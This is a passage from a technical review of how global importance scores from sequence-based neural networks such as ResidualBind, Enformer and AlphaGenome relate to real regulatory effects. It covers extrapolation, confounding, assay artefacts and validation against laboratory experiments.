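In the earlier example where $M$ and $C$ always occur together, embedding $M$ alone scored 3 under the rule $3M$ and 0 under the equally good rule $3C$. In fact, the score could be any number. For any value of $k$, the function

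$$f = 3M + k(M-C)$$

fits perfectly, because $M-C$ is zero in every training sequence. The score for $M$ alone is $3+k$, and the data provide no information about $k$.

Something other than the data then determines the score. Suppose the model is $f=aM+bC$ and it learns by gradient descent, which repeatedly adjusts $a$ and $b$ to reduce the error. Because $M$ and $C$ are always equal in training, every step changes $a$ and $b$ by the same amount. Their sum reaches 3, but their difference never changes from its random starting value:

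| Starting values | Values after training | Score for $M$ alone |
|---|---|---|
| $a=0.4,\ b=-0.2$ | $a=1.8,\ b=1.2$ | 1.8 |
| $a=-0.5,\ b=0.3$ | $a=1.1,\ b=1.9$ | 1.1 |

Both models fit the training data perfectly, so no test on similar data could distinguish them. Retraining would reveal the problem here, but it won't always. With a small penalty on large weights, $a$ and $b$ would both end up close to 1.5 from any starting point, so the retrained models would agree on a score that comes from the penalty.

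Less extreme gaps occur even in the RNAcompete data. If the letters were random, about three of the RNAs used to train one ResidualBind network would contain two separate copies of UGCAUG, and the expected number with three copies would be 0.004. The predictions for three copies are therefore almost certainly extrapolations. RNAs with several imperfect binding sites are much more common, and the network may have learned from them to add up sites. Still, the constant increase for each added copy partly reflects how this network extrapolates.

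### The criticism of permutation methods

Statisticians have raised the same problem with permutation importance, a popular method for data in tables that shuffles one feature's values across the rows and measures how much the model's error increases. In *Unrestricted permutation forces extrapolation*, Hooker, Mentch and Zhou (2021) object that shuffling forces the model to make predictions where it has little or no data. In *Trustworthy Feature Importance Avoids Unrestricted Permutations*, Borgonovo, Cappelli and colleagues (2026) give examples of the impossible combinations that shuffling can create, such as retired children and people who finished high school before they were born.

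An earlier version of the criticism, *Unrestricted Permutation forces Extrapolation* (2019), describes simulations with two strongly correlated features, $x_1$ and $x_2$. The outcome was $x_1$ plus noise, so $x_2$ had no effect. The predictions of 100 neural networks varied much more away from the data than near it, and this variation can make a feature look important.

Random forests, which average the predictions of many decision trees, had a different problem. Because the two features were almost interchangeable in the data, some trees used $x_2$ in place of $x_1$. This caused little error near the data, but elsewhere it made the predictions depend on $x_2$. Averaging 100 forests did not remove the bias.

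A global importance analysis measures changes in predictions instead of errors, but the criticism still applies because the researcher embeds the pattern in backgrounds without regard to the features that usually accompany it. Embedding $M$ this way removed the contribution of $C$ in the earlier example. The procedure also creates combinations of features that are absent from the network's training data.

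Hooker and colleagues recommend either drawing the feature's new values from its distribution given the other features or training a new model without the feature's information. Both normally require at least one more model. Borgonovo and colleagues offer a version of the first method, in which they transform each feature to follow a normal distribution and shuffle only the part of it that the other features do not predict. They prove that the new points follow the same distribution as the original data if the dependence between the features has a particular Gaussian form.

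These remedies change the question, however. In a linear model where feature $x_j$ has coefficient $\beta_j$, the 2019 version shows that permutation importance is proportional to

$$\beta_j^2\,\mathrm{Var}(x_j),$$

while the conditional version is proportional to

$$\beta_j^2\,\mathrm{Var}(x_j \mid \text{other features}).$$

For two normally distributed features with a correlation of 0.9, the conditional variance is $1-0.9^2=0.19$ of the total, so the importance falls by 81%, although the model's response to a change in $x_j$ is the same. The lower number is reasonable if the researcher wants to know how much information a feature adds to the others, but it does not measure the effect of changing the feature.

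The conflict is greatest when $M$ and $C$ always occur together. A method that stays within the data cannot separate them, so it gives no effect for $M$ alone. That is sensible if the question is about binding, but if the question is about the network, the researcher can compute the effect by giving the network a sequence that contains $M$ but not $C$.

### Whether distribution shift matters for one trained model

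Hase, Xie and Bansal (2021) argue in *The Out-of-Distribution Problem in Explainability and Search Methods for Feature Importance Explanations* that when replacing a feature changes a single trained model's prediction, the replacement is unambiguously the cause. They are answering a common objection that when a model does worse after a feature is removed, nobody can tell whether the cause is the lost information or the unfamiliar input. They reply that asking what the prediction would have been if the altered input had been familiar means asking about a different model, trained on different data.

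This reply is right about the model effect. A network's function includes its outputs for strange inputs, so a global importance score describes that function correctly whatever backgrounds are chosen. This may even make the score useful, for example to someone who plans to use the network on synthetic sequences.

Hase and colleagues still think explanations should avoid unfamiliar inputs, but for a different reason. People expect an importance score to reflect what a model learned from its data. For unfamiliar inputs, the score depends heavily on the random seed and on assumptions built into the model and its training, as it did for $a$ and $b$ above. Hase and colleagues call such explanations "socially misaligned", meaning that they convey a different kind of information than people expect.

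The clearest example is a language model trained to classify single words as positive or negative. To measure a word's importance, a researcher replaces it with a placeholder that never appeared in training. Every importance score then depends on the model's prediction for the placeholder, which it could not have learned from the training data.

To solve this, they included altered inputs in training. For each text in a batch, they added a copy with between 50% and 95% of its words removed and kept the original label. Accuracy on ordinary test data fell by an average of 0.7 percentage points across six datasets, while accuracy on altered inputs improved by up to 22.9 points. Removing the words that random search chose as most important also lowered the model's confidence by up to 24 points less than in a normally trained model. This smaller drop shows that part of the words' apparent importance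 had come from the unfamiliarity of the altered inputs.

Keeping the original label on a shuffled sequence would often be a mistake for DNA or RNA, since shuffling usually destroys the site that the protein binds. Measuring random sequences in the laboratory and training on the results would be better, and the diverse RNAcompete pool already comes close to this. Either way, retraining produces a new network, whose importance scores may not describe the old one.

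### Realistic or random backgrounds

Realistic backgrounds are closer to the network's training data, but they contain other patterns. Koo and colleagues warn that patterns persisting across real sequences may confound the analysis. With paired predictions, they may instead cause effect modification, as when $C$ was present in 90% of the backgrounds. Random backgrounds break up these patterns but may be unlike any real sequence.

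The conflict is mild for ResidualBind, because its training sequences were close to random, but severe for Enformer. Toneyan and Koo acknowledged that predictions for altered sequences may be less reliable, and tried to limit the problem by staying close to genomic sequences, repeating the shuffles and using controls. Liu and colleagues used real DNA from inaccessible regions with matched GC content as backgrounds. These backgrounds are a good compromise for measuring what motifs can do by themselves, but are less suitable for measuring what a motif adds in a region that is already active.

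It is therefore best to start with backgrounds from the population the researcher wants to describe, then check the results with a second kind of background. A comparison should use the same backgrounds for every pattern or position, so that differences between scores do not come from the backgrounds. CREME's *Usage* page lists a setting that keeps the backgrounds the same in tests of distance.

If the two kinds of background give different scores, the researcher can look for the reason. Suppose a motif scores 1.0 in dinucleotide shuffles and 0.3 in real sequences, many of which contain $C$. The researcher can embed $C$ in the shuffles and measure the motif again. If the score falls to about 0.3, an interaction with $C$ probably explains the difference. If it stays at 1.0, and retrained networks agree about the real sequences but disagree about the shuffles, extrapolation is the more likely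 explanation.

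## From the model's response to an effect in the real system

A global importance score can be precise, and agree across backgrounds and retrained networks, even though the network is wrong about real molecules. To read the score as a real effect, a researcher has to assume something about the network's errors. Let $g(x)$ be the true mean outcome if somebody made the sequence $x$ and measured it without any artefact, and let $e(x)=f(x)-g(x)$ be the network's error. Since $g=f-e$, the real effect of embedding the pattern is

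$$E[g(x^{\phi,i})-g(x)] = E[f(x^{\phi,i})-f(x)] - \left(E[e(x^{\phi,i})]-E[e(x)]\right).$$

The first term on the right is the score, so the score misses the real effect by

$$E[e(x^{\phi,i})]-E[e(x)].$$

The network's errors only need to have the same mean with and without the pattern. If the network's predictions are 0.3 too high for every RNA, the subtraction removes the excess. It also removes any error that depends only on letters outside the pattern, because both copies of the background contain those letters. But if the network overestimates the effect of UGCAUG by 0.3, only the edited copy has the error, and the score is 0.3 too high however many backgrounds the researcher draws. A placebo-corrected score removes a little more, namely any error that the pattern and the placebo share.

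If $f=0.7g$, every score is 70% of the real effect, but the patterns are still ranked correctly. Koo and colleagues tested ResidualBind by correlating its predictions with measurements. This test cannot detect an error of scale, because multiplying all the predictions by 0.7 does not change the correlation.

### Three parts of the error

Two more functions help to separate the possible faults. Let $m(x)$ be the mean measurement for sequence $x$ in the population that supplied the training data, and let $r(x)$ be the mean reading that the same assay would give if somebody made $x$. Then

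$$f-g=(f-m)+(m-r)+(r-g).$$

| Part | Source | Can held-out data reveal it? |
|---|---|---|
| $f-m$ | The network has learned the data badly | Often |
| $m-r$ | Causes outside the input accompany the pattern in the training data | No |
| $r-g$ | The assay has artefacts | No |

Each part contributes its own difference between the edited and unedited sequences. Held-out data normally come from the same population and assay as the training data, so they contain the same outside causes and artefacts. A network that reproduces the held-out data perfectly has $f=m$, but $f$ may still be far from $g$.

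### What accuracy can and cannot detect

Even when a network has learned the function badly, its overall accuracy is a poor guide to whether a particular score is right. Suppose that 1% of the test sequences contain the pattern. Network A overrates every sequence with the pattern by 1 and is exactly right on the rest. Network B is off by 0.5 on every sequence, upwards or downwards at random. Leaving measurement noise aside, A has a mean squared error of $0.01\times1^2=0.01$ and B has one of 0.25. Despite its lower error, A gives the pattern a score that is too high by 0.99. B's score is correct apart from sampling error, because its errors average out.

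There is a limit to how wrong A could have been. Let $d=f-m$, and let $p$ be the share of test sequences that contain the pattern. Those sequences alone contribute $p$ times their mean squared error to the total $E[d^2]$, and a squared mean is never larger than the mean of the squares. If the edited sequences resemble the test sequences with the pattern, then

$$\left|E[d(x^{\phi,i})]\right| \le \sqrt{\frac{E[d^2]}{p}}.$$

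For A this gives $\sqrt{0.01/0.01}=1$, which equals its error. The guarantee weakens as the pattern gets rarer, and there is none if the edited sequences are unlike anything in the test set.

A more direct check is to average the measured value minus the prediction over the test sequences that contain the pattern. For RBFOX1, the correlation of 0.83 leaves about 31% of the variance unexplained, so these differences have a standard deviation of about 0.56. The test half of the RNAcompete pool has roughly 500 RNAs with UGCAUG, so the standard error of the average is 0.025. An average close to zero would rule out a large learning error for the motif, at least in sequences like those in the pool.

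Accuracy still matters. In *General Pitfalls of Model-Agnostic Interpretation Methods for Machine Learning Models*, Molnar, König and colleagues (2020) warn that an interpretation "can only be as good as its underlying model". They fitted three models to data generated from the rule $X_1^2+X_2-5X_1X_2$ plus noise. The linear model could not represent the rule, and the random forest fitted the noise in its training data. The support vector machine had low error on both training and test data, and its estimated effects were closest to the true ones.

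In another of their simulations, 20 features had no relation to the outcome, but a model trained on a small sample used them anyway. Shapley values showed which features affected the model's predictions, while permutation importance on test data was about zero for every feature. Both results were correct, but only the second is informative about the system that generated the data. Molnar and colleagues also list unjustified causal interpretation as a pitfall and note that interpretation methods give no warning when something is wrong.

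### A cause outside the input

In an earlier example, a feature $C$ of the sequence often accompanied the motif $M$, and a perfect network still gave the motif's correct effect. Now suppose that the companion is a cause $U$ that the network's input does not contain. It could be a binding site beyond the stretch of DNA that the network reads, or a chemical mark on the DNA. The outcome is

$$y=M+2U,$$

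and $U$ is present in 80% of the sequences with $M$ and 20% of those without it.

The numbers are the same as for $C$, so the mean outcome is again 2.6 with the motif and 0.4 without it. Even the best possible predictor can only return these two means, so the score is their difference, 2.2. The real effect is 1, because writing $M$ into a DNA molecule would not change $U$.

The error formula accounts for the difference. If half of the sequences have $M$, then half have $U$. Making a sequence with the motif would give a mean outcome of $1+2\times0.5=2$, and making one without it would give 1. The network's errors are therefore $+0.6$ and $-0.6$, and the score is too high by $0.6-(-0.6)=1.2$.

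Random backgrounds do not fix this, because the researcher randomises only the letters of the sequence, and $U$ is not one of them. Every local effect is 2.2, so the standard error is zero. Retrained networks would give the same score, no model could predict held-out data better, and the mean residual for sequences with the motif would be zero. The score can also have the wrong sign. If the rule were $y=-M+2U$, the mean outcome would be 0.6 with the motif and 0.4 without it, so a motif that lowers the outcome by 1 would get a score of $+0.2$.

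But the score of 2.2 could also be right. Suppose $U$ stands for open DNA and the protein that binds $M$ opens up the surrounding DNA, so adding the motif raises the frequency of $U$ from 20% to 80%. The real effect of adding $M$ is then $1+2\times0.6=2.2$. The training data would be identical in the two cases, so we need outside knowledge or an experiment to tell them apart.

Zhan and Wu (2026) describe the same ambiguity in real data in *From reference-genome prediction to causal generalization*, a review of sequence models for plants. Open DNA may cause a gene's activity, result from it, or reflect some other process. They add that regulatory elements far from their genes are widespread in maize, so a model that reads only the DNA near a gene may omit them. A longer input would turn such an element from a $U$ into a $C$, but Zhan and Wu caution that a longer input does not by itself guarantee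 insight into mechanism.

### The back-door condition

The difference between $C$ and $U$ is an instance of a general result about partial dependence, a common way to summarise how a model's predictions depend on some of its inputs. Let $x_S$ be the inputs of interest and $x_R$ the rest. *Causality Learning* (2020) gives the definition

$$\mathrm{PD}(x_S)=E_{x_R}\left[f(x_S,x_R)\right],$$

where the average runs over the usual distribution of $x_R$. If $x_S$ is the stretch of letters at the pattern's position, this is the mean prediction for the edited backgrounds. A global importance score is that partial dependence minus the mean prediction for the unedited ones.

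Zhao and Hastie showed in 2021, as *Why You Should Not Trust Interpretations in Machine Learning* (2024) recounts, that partial dependence estimates the causal effect on the real outcome if $x_R$ satisfies the back-door criterion. This criterion comes from Judea Pearl and has two requirements:

- the other inputs block every path between $x_S$ and the outcome that begins with an arrow into $x_S$, such as a path through a common cause;
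- none of the other inputs is an effect of $x_S$.

When both hold, Pearl's adjustment formula gives the mean outcome after an intervention:

$$E[y\mid do(x_S)] = E_{x_R}\left[E[y\mid x_S,x_R]\right].$$

Replacing the inner expectation with an accurate $f$ turns the right side into the partial dependence.

Suppose $M$ and $C$ occur together because evolution favoured the combination. The path from $M$ back through their shared history and then through $C$ to the outcome is blocked, because $C$ is also an input. The corresponding path through $U$ stays open, because no letter in the input encodes $U$.

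The requirement about effects matters for networks that take other inputs as well as the sequence. Zhan and Wu describe DeepCBA, which predicts gene expression in maize from the sequence, the accessibility of the DNA and its contacts with other parts of the genome. Suppose that $y=M+2A$, where $M$ is the motif and $A$ is accessibility, and that the motif raises the frequency of $A$ from 20% to 80%. Adding the motif to the sequence without changing the accessibility input gives a score of 1, which this time is too low, because adding the motif to real DNA would raise the outcome by 2.2 on average.

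*Causal Dependence Plots* (2023) shows that partial dependence plots display natural direct effects, which are the effects of changing one input while all the others keep the values they had before the intervention. Its alternative, a plot of the total effect, requires a causal model of how the inputs affect one another, which the analyst must assume or learn from data. Even this plot shows an effect only on the model's output.

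### When some causes are unobserved

Cheng and colleagues' theorem, described earlier, excludes unobserved variables, but their paper also covers the case where an unobserved variable $U$ directly causes the outcome. An observed feature that causes $U$ is an "activator", and one that $U$ causes is a "proxy". If every such $U$ has an activator or a proxy among the inputs, and the paper's other conditions hold, changing any activator, proxy or observed direct cause has a nonzero average effect on the model's prediction.

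They treat activators and proxies as suitable substitutes for $U$. This makes sense for helping experts judge whether a model relies on sensible features, but it is much less helpful to somebody who wants to edit DNA. Suppose that $y=2U$, with $U$ again present in 80% of sequences with $M$ and 20% of those without it. The motif's score is 1.2. Adding $M$ to the DNA raises the outcome by 1.2 if $M$ is an activator that raises the frequency of $U$ from 20% to 80%, but has no effect if $M$ is only a proxy.

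Other features can get a nonzero effect without being a cause, an activator or a proxy. Suppose a thermometer's reading is the outdoor temperature plus a calibration error, and a model predicts demand for heating from the reading and the error. The best model subtracts the error from the reading, so changing the error changes the prediction even though it doesn't affect demand. The error is statistically independent of demand, and Cheng and colleagues prove that, assuming faithfulness, a test for independence can catch such cases. Without that assumption, the test would also discard the earlier motif that was independent of binding even though adding it raised binding from 20% to 80%. Some false positives from chains of hidden causes pass the test, but Cheng and colleagues found them rare in experiments on partly simulated data.

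If $U$ has neither an observed cause nor an observed effect, they consider a causal reading impossible, and add that the model's accuracy would be low. Their concern is justified if $U$ and $M$ share a hidden cause, because that cause could produce the score of 2.2 in the earlier example. But the rule is too strict if $U$ is independent of the inputs. If $U$ were present in half of the sequences with the motif and half of those without it, the best predictions under $y=M+2U$ would be 2 with the motif and 1 without it, and the score would be the correct 1. Predictions for single sequences would still be poor, since $U$ varies and has twice the effect of $M$. Randomised trials rely on the same independence, because randomisation makes unknown causes of death equally common in both arms on average.

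These theorems also concern only whether an effect is zero, so a score of 2.2 for a motif whose real effect is 1 would count as a success.

### Artefacts of the assay

The response to G and C in the RNAcompete networks may be an artefact of the measurement. Koo and colleagues first noticed it in the attributions for the RNAs with the highest scores, which gave weight to Gs and Cs near the 3' end, where the RNA strand finishes. From the embeddings of GCGCGC described earlier, with each protein's best six-letter pattern at the centre, they calculated the ratio

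$$\frac{\text{global importance of the pattern with GCGCGC}}{\text{global importance of the pattern alone}}.$$

If a pattern scored 1.0 alone and 1.3 with GCGCGC, the ratio would be 1.3. They calculated this ratio for every experiment and for both ends of the RNA. Nearly all the networks responded to GCGCGC near the 3' end, but by different amounts. Structure-prediction software found no consistent folding preference that might explain the response.

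The breadth of the finding is a reason to suspect an artefact, because the proteins belong to many families and have different motifs, but the experiments share one RNA pool and one protocol. This is not conclusive, since many RNA-binding proteins could have a mild preference for G and C. The binding score is also a log-ratio, so a bias would cancel unless it affected the two readings differently. One control would be to run the protocol without the protein. If the recovered RNA showed a similar preference for G and C, that would point to the protocol as the source.

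#### Enzymes that prefer certain letters

Some artefacts are understood well enough to remove. *Positional interpretation of cis-regulatory code and nucleosome organization with deep learning models* (McAnany, Weilert and colleagues, 2026) examines two assays that use enzymes to cut DNA. ATAC-seq measures accessibility with the enzyme Tn5. MNase-seq maps nucleosomes, the protein spools that DNA winds around, with an enzyme that cuts the DNA between them. Both enzymes cut some sequences more readily than others, so the readings partly reflect the DNA sequence at the cutting site.

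A network trained on such readings has to learn the enzyme's preferences to predict them well. In the Stowers Institute's *Stowers scientists develop a new way to visualize what AI models learn* (2026), Julia Zeitlinger, who led the research, explains that her group already has the data, so it usually doesn't need predictions. It wants to find out what a model had to learn to reproduce the data.

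The group's method, pairwise influence by sequence attribution (PISA), calculates how much each letter of the input contributes to the predicted reading at each position. The result is a grid, whereas most attribution methods give each letter a single number for the whole output. Enzyme bias appears in the grid as a narrow diagonal band because it acts within about ten letters of the cut, but biological effects can reach much further. In a network for fruit fly embryos, one binding site for the protein Zelda affected predicted accessibility over about 800 letters. Before correction, the enzyme's band overshadowed the effects of that site and its two neighbours.

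For ATAC-seq, McAnany and colleagues used an existing correction that involves two networks. The first learns to predict the readings from closed DNA, where the enzyme's preferences account for most of the variation, and the second learns what the first leaves unexplained. The second network's grid showed the three Zelda sites without the diagonal band.

MNase-seq required a new approach. Each DNA fragment from a nucleosome has two ends, and a letter that affects the nucleosome's position should affect both. A letter that affects only one end probably affects where the enzyme cuts. McAnany and colleagues trained a network on yeast data to predict the two ends separately, then subtracted one set of contributions from the other. This cancelled most of the effects on nucleosomes and left the enzyme's bias, which they used to train a bias network. After correction, the important motifs were ones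 that biologists already knew to affect nucleosomes. The uncorrected network had mixed these with many motifs that reflected the enzyme's bias.

The correction removed more bias than two alternatives, one of which learned the enzyme's preferences from DNA stripped of its proteins. However, the comparison measured bias by the strength of the local band in the PISA grid, which is the signal the subtraction was designed to isolate. The correction could also remove a real effect that occurs on only one side of a nucleosome.

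Enzyme bias can distort a global importance score. MNase cuts sequences rich in A and T more readily, so embedding an AT-rich pattern would change the predicted cuts around it, and a researcher could mistake the change for an effect on nucleosomes. Averaging over backgrounds would not remove this error, because it comes from the pattern embedded in all of them. Computing the score with the corrected network would remove most of it.

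The choice of output also matters, because the bias in the ATAC-seq network showed up more strongly in the shape of the predicted profile than in the total number of reads. A score based on the total would be less affected by this bias, but it could miss real effects. McAnany and colleagues found that repeats of the letters CA lower accessibility at their centre and raise it on either side. When they replaced 712 of these repeats with random letters in the model's input, the dip disappeared but the total barely changed.

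Artefacts can come from the genome as well as from enzymes. Zhan and Wu give the example of the hexaploid kiwifruit, which has six sets of chromosomes. A short stretch of sequenced DNA may match several nearly identical places in the genome, so places with different regulatory states can appear similar in the data.

### Random libraries and natural genomes

The training data determine how likely causes outside the input are to distort a score. Nagai and colleagues distinguish two main kinds of data. Profiling assays such as ATAC-seq measure DNA in its natural place in the genome. Reporter assays measure large collections of natural or synthetic DNA pieces, all under the same conditions. The pieces are either on DNA separate from the chromosomes or inserted into the genome by a virus.

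When experimenters choose the letters at random, a motif can occur together with an outside cause only by chance. In the example with $U$, the cause would be equally common in sequences with and without the motif, and a perfect predictor would give the correct score of 1. RNAcompete's designed pool has much the same advantage because its RNAs share one test tube and have no genomic surroundings.

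Natural fragments in a reporter assay are an intermediate case. The assay puts each fragment in the same new surroundings, which removes causes that lay outside the fragment in the genome. But patterns that evolved together within a fragment still occur together, so a network may have trouble separating their effects.

| Training data | Outside causes that accompany the pattern | Patterns within a sequence | Where the effect applies |
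|---|---|---|---|
| Random sequences | Only by chance | Nearly independent | The assay |
| Natural fragments in a reporter | Mostly removed | Often correlated | The assay |
| Natural genome | Likely | Often correlated | The cells studied |

The drawback of a random library is its artificial setting. Zhan and Wu warn that DNA outside the chromosomes may lack its natural packaging, chemical marks and long-range contacts, and they regard reporter results as measures of "intrinsic or assay-specific regulatory potential". Profiling assays measure DNA in its natural setting, but their data are observational. Zhan and Wu do not consider high accuracy on held-out parts of a genome to be evidence that a model has recovered causal rules.

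A random library is therefore the better training set for learning what a motif does in a controlled setting. Neither kind of data is enough to predict what deleting the motif would do in a living plant. Zhan and Wu recommend using reporter assays for broad exploration and then editing the genome to confirm the causes. Random sequences also do not prevent assay artefacts, as the unexplained response to G and C in RNAcompete shows.

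### External and construct validity

König, Pawelczyk and colleagues (2026), in *Validity Threats for Foundation Model Research*, provide useful names for these gaps. They wrote about experiments on training large AI models, where researchers often use a small model in place of a large one, but their terms also fit an analysis that uses a network in place of a laboratory. They adapt four kinds of validity from the social sciences:

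- *statistical validity*: the estimate is reliable given the size of the sample;
- *internal validity*: it reflects a genuine causal effect;
- *external validity*: the effect also applies in the setting of interest;
- *construct validity*: the treatment and outcome are the ones that the research question is about.

A score from 1,000 backgrounds has good statistical and internal validity as a claim about the network, but it lacks internal validity as a claim about real DNA if the training data contain a cause like $U$ that occurs with the motif.

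External validity can fail even if the network has learned its data perfectly. For example, the Widom 601 sequence positions nucleosomes strongly in a test tube. McAnany and colleagues inserted it into 50 random stretches of yeast DNA and averaged their network's outputs, much as in a global importance analysis. The predicted effect in living yeast was very small, which agrees with earlier observations.

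Even within one organism, a motif's effect can vary with conditions. Zhan and Wu mention motifs that occur in the promoters of both leaf and root genes but activate them mainly during drought or cold. The DNA sequence stays the same as conditions change, so "the real effect of the motif" is defined only for a particular tissue and set of conditions.

Construct validity fails when a study measures a different outcome from the one in the question. RNAcompete measures competitive binding in a test tube, while the question is usually about binding in a cell. König and colleagues describe a similar problem in privacy research. To estimate how much private data a language model would reveal after its original training, researchers often fine-tune a finished model on the data several times. This tends to overestimate the leakage, because a model usually forgets an example that appears once, early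 in training.

König and colleagues point out that small models alone cannot show whether a result holds for large ones, which requires experiments at the larger scale. Similarly, calculations with a network cannot establish that its errors are equal with and without a pattern. To check this, the researcher has to make some of the sequences and measure them in the setting of interest.

The number can be modest. Suppose a researcher measures 50 backgrounds with and without the pattern, and the measured local effects differ from the predicted ones with a standard deviation of 0.6. The average difference estimates how far the score is off. Adding it to a score from 1,000 other backgrounds, whose predicted local effects have a standard deviation of 0.8, gives a corrected estimate with a standard error of

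$$\sqrt{\frac{0.8^2}{1000}+\frac{0.6^2}{50}}=0.089.$$

If the differences are unrelated to the predictions, the measured local effects have a standard deviation of $\sqrt{0.8^2+0.6^2}=1$, and the 50 pairs alone would give a standard error of 0.141. The network then makes the experiment more precise, and the estimate no longer depends on the network being right.

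## How the scores compare with laboratory experiments

The 50 measured pairs in that example would test the score as well as correct it. In a fair test, the experimenter uses sequences that were not in the network's training data and makes the same edit in real molecules that the researcher made in the network's input.

The test should also compare the sizes of the effects, because direction alone is easy to get right. If 80% of the motifs in an experiment raise the outcome, a network that predicts a rise for every motif gets 80% of the directions right. A better check is to fit a line,

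$$\text{measured effect} = a + b\times\text{predicted effect}.$$

When both effects are on the same scale, an accurate network gives $a$ close to 0 and $b$ close to 1. If $b$ is 5, every predicted effect is five times too small, and a correlation would not reveal this error.

Massively parallel reporter assays come closest to the trial that Koo and Ploenzke imagined. Experimenters make thousands of short DNA sequences, put them into cells next to a reporter gene and measure how active that gene becomes. They choose the letters in each sequence, so they can make the same background with and without a motif. Chance largely determines which cells receive which sequence. The main difference from the imagined trial is that experimenters often use only a few backgrounds instead of a random sample of them.

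### RBFOX1 variants and binding affinity

Koo and colleagues changed one letter of UGCAUG at a time, computed the global importance of each variant, and compared these scores with binding strengths that another group had measured by surface plasmon resonance rather than RNAcompete. This technique fixes one molecule to a metal surface and uses changes in reflected light to measure how much of the other molecule binds to it. The result is a dissociation constant $K_D$, the concentration at which half of the binding sites are occupied, so a mutation that weakens binding raises $K_D$.

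The scores correlated with $\ln(K_D^{\text{variant}}/K_D^{\text{UGCAUG}})$ (p = 0.0015), which makes chance an unlikely explanation. The p-value doesn't show how close the agreement was, because it also depends on the number of variants. A six-letter motif has only 18 single-letter variants, so the sample was small. This p-value corresponds to a correlation of about 0.69 in absolute size with 18 variants and about 0.91 with eight.

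The two assays have different protocols, so an artefact of RNAcompete probably would not produce this agreement. But the check covers only one protein, which has a well-known motif, and the two quantities have different units, so it can test the ranking of the variants but not the size of their effects. It also does not test the response to G and C or whether the effects of several copies are additive.

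### Enformer on promoters and distant enhancers

Karollus, Mauermeier and Gagneur (2023), in *Current sequence-based models capture gene expression determinants in promoters*, made a much larger comparison. They reconstructed the DNA sequences from several published experiments, ran Enformer and earlier networks on them, and compared the predictions with the measurements. The networks were trained on natural genomes, so good predictions for natural genes would not have shown that they had learned causes.

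In one reporter experiment, researchers inserted 133 different binding sites into two backgrounds. This design is close to a laboratory version of a global importance analysis, but with two backgrounds instead of 1,000. Enformer's predictions correlated with the measured activity at 0.75 in one background and 0.73 in the other. The choice of background mattered more in another part of the experiment, which combined six common promoter motifs in five backgrounds. The correlations were 0.78 and 0.59 in two of these backgrounds and not significant in the other three.

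A test of the TATA box shows that a network and an experiment can agree for an unexpected reason. When experimenters moved this motif along a promoter, the correlation between predicted and measured activity was about 0.9, and both fell sharply when the motif was around position $-50$. Karollus and colleagues then moved a run of unknown letters along the promoter as a placebo, and the prediction fell at the same place. The network was responding to the letters ATTGG there, which are part of another known motif, the CAT-box. The TATA box therefore probably reduced activity by overwriting a useful site, both in the computer and in the cells, rather than because it works better at other positions. An edit made in the laboratory has the same by-products as the simulated edit, so agreement supports the predicted effect of the edit but not necessarily the explanation for it.

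#### Right on average, wrong about the surroundings

In another experiment, researchers inserted six promoters at thousands of places in the genome. Enformer ranked the promoters correctly by their median activity. But for a single promoter, the correlation between predicted and measured activity across locations was only 0.24 to 0.4. A network can therefore rank patterns correctly by their typical effect and still predict poorly how their effects vary between backgrounds.

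Enformer did worse on enhancers. In a reporter assay that combined 1,000 promoter fragments with 1,000 enhancer fragments, the correlation between its estimates and the measured values was 0.81 for promoter strength but only 0.137 for enhancer strength. Enformer had not been trained on the small circles of DNA used in the assay, so Karollus and colleagues also looked at enhancers in their natural locations in the genome.

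The enhancer measurements came from experiments with CRISPR interference, which silences a chosen stretch of DNA without cutting it out. Silencing the median validated enhancer changed its gene's expression by about 20%. Shuffling the enhancer's letters in Enformer's input changed the predicted expression by a median of only about 4%. Shuffling letters is not quite the same as silencing DNA, and choosing enhancers with statistically significant effects tends to exaggerate the measured changes. Neither seems likely to explain a fivefold gap, especially as the predicted effects shrank much faster with distance from the gene than the measured ones.

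#### Effects on different scales

Karollus and colleagues also found a problem with effect sizes that the correlations within each gene did not reveal. For single-letter changes in the regulatory DNA of two genes, F9 and LDLR, the correlations between predicted and measured effects were 0.30 and 0.64. Pooling the two sets reduced the correlation to 0.1, because the same predicted effect corresponded to very different measured effects at the two genes. The cause could be Enformer or the assay. A researcher could still compare mutations within one of these genes, but a ranking across both would be misleading.

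Enformer's predictions of DNA accessibility were more consistent. At most of the genes, a predicted change of 0.65 on a base-2 logarithmic scale corresponded to a measured change in activity of about 1. This error is easier to correct because a single scaling factor roughly fixes it everywhere.

### Newer models on the same questions

The 2023 enhancer result comes from an older generation of models. *Advancing regulatory variant effect prediction with AlphaGenome* (2026) introduced a network that reads a million letters of DNA and predicts 11 kinds of measurement, including several of gene expression or accessibility. On data from CRISPR interference, AlphaGenome was better than Borzoi, an earlier network, at identifying which enhancers affect which genes, particularly when the enhancer and gene were more than 10,000 letters apart. Without training on this task, AlphaGenome performed within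 1% of a model built for it.

This is clear progress, but both networks still underestimated the effects of very distant enhancers, and the AlphaGenome paper lists elements more than 100,000 letters away as an unsolved problem. Identifying enhancers is also easier than predicting how large their effects are. Even Enformer predicted somewhat larger effects for validated enhancers than for other candidates, but the predicted effects were much too small.

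AlphaGenome's developers also tested it on reporter assays that measured the effects of nearly every single-letter change in short stretches of DNA. Its accessibility predictions for the matching cell type had an average correlation of 0.57 with the measured effects, about the same as the best earlier models. Fitting a regression to its predictions for many cell types and kinds of measurement raised this to 0.65. The developers calculated a correlation for each stretch of DNA separately and then averaged them, so the average would not reveal a mismatch like the one between F9 and LDLR.

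### Removing a binding site or removing the protein

In *Functional motif detection via in silico ablation using AlphaGenome*, Liang, Dziadowicz and colleagues (2026) tested AlphaGenome's predictions for individual motifs. They found 11 possible binding sites for the protein C/EBPβ near the gene TSC22D3. They deleted each site from the network's input and recorded the change in predicted H3K27ac, a chemical mark common at active enhancers. For each site, they also made 3,000 control deletions of the same length at random positions, and counted the site's effect as significant if it fell outside the middle 95% of the control effects.

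Deleting motifs 5 and 7 significantly lowered the predicted mark, deleting motif 3 raised it, and the other eight deletions had no clear effect. Running 11 tests would produce, on average, about one false positive for every two such studies. None of the three effects would pass a Bonferroni correction, because their p-values were 0.014, 0.016 and 0.046 and the corrected threshold is 0.0045.

Liang and colleagues compared these predictions with measurements from myeloma cells with the gene for C/EBPβ knocked out. Some of these cells also received dexamethasone, a drug that strongly activates TSC22D3. In the cells without the drug, only five of the sites lay in regions with enough of the mark to measure a change.

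| Motif | Site deleted (prediction) | Protein removed, untreated cells | Protein removed, cells given dexamethasone |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | Mark rises | Mark falls | Mark falls |
| 4 | No clear effect | Mark falls | Mark falls |
| 5 | Mark falls | Mark falls | Mark falls |
| 7 | Mark falls | No clear effect | Mark falls |
| 8 | No clear effect | No clear effect | Mark falls |
| Other six | No clear effect | Not measurable | Mark falls |

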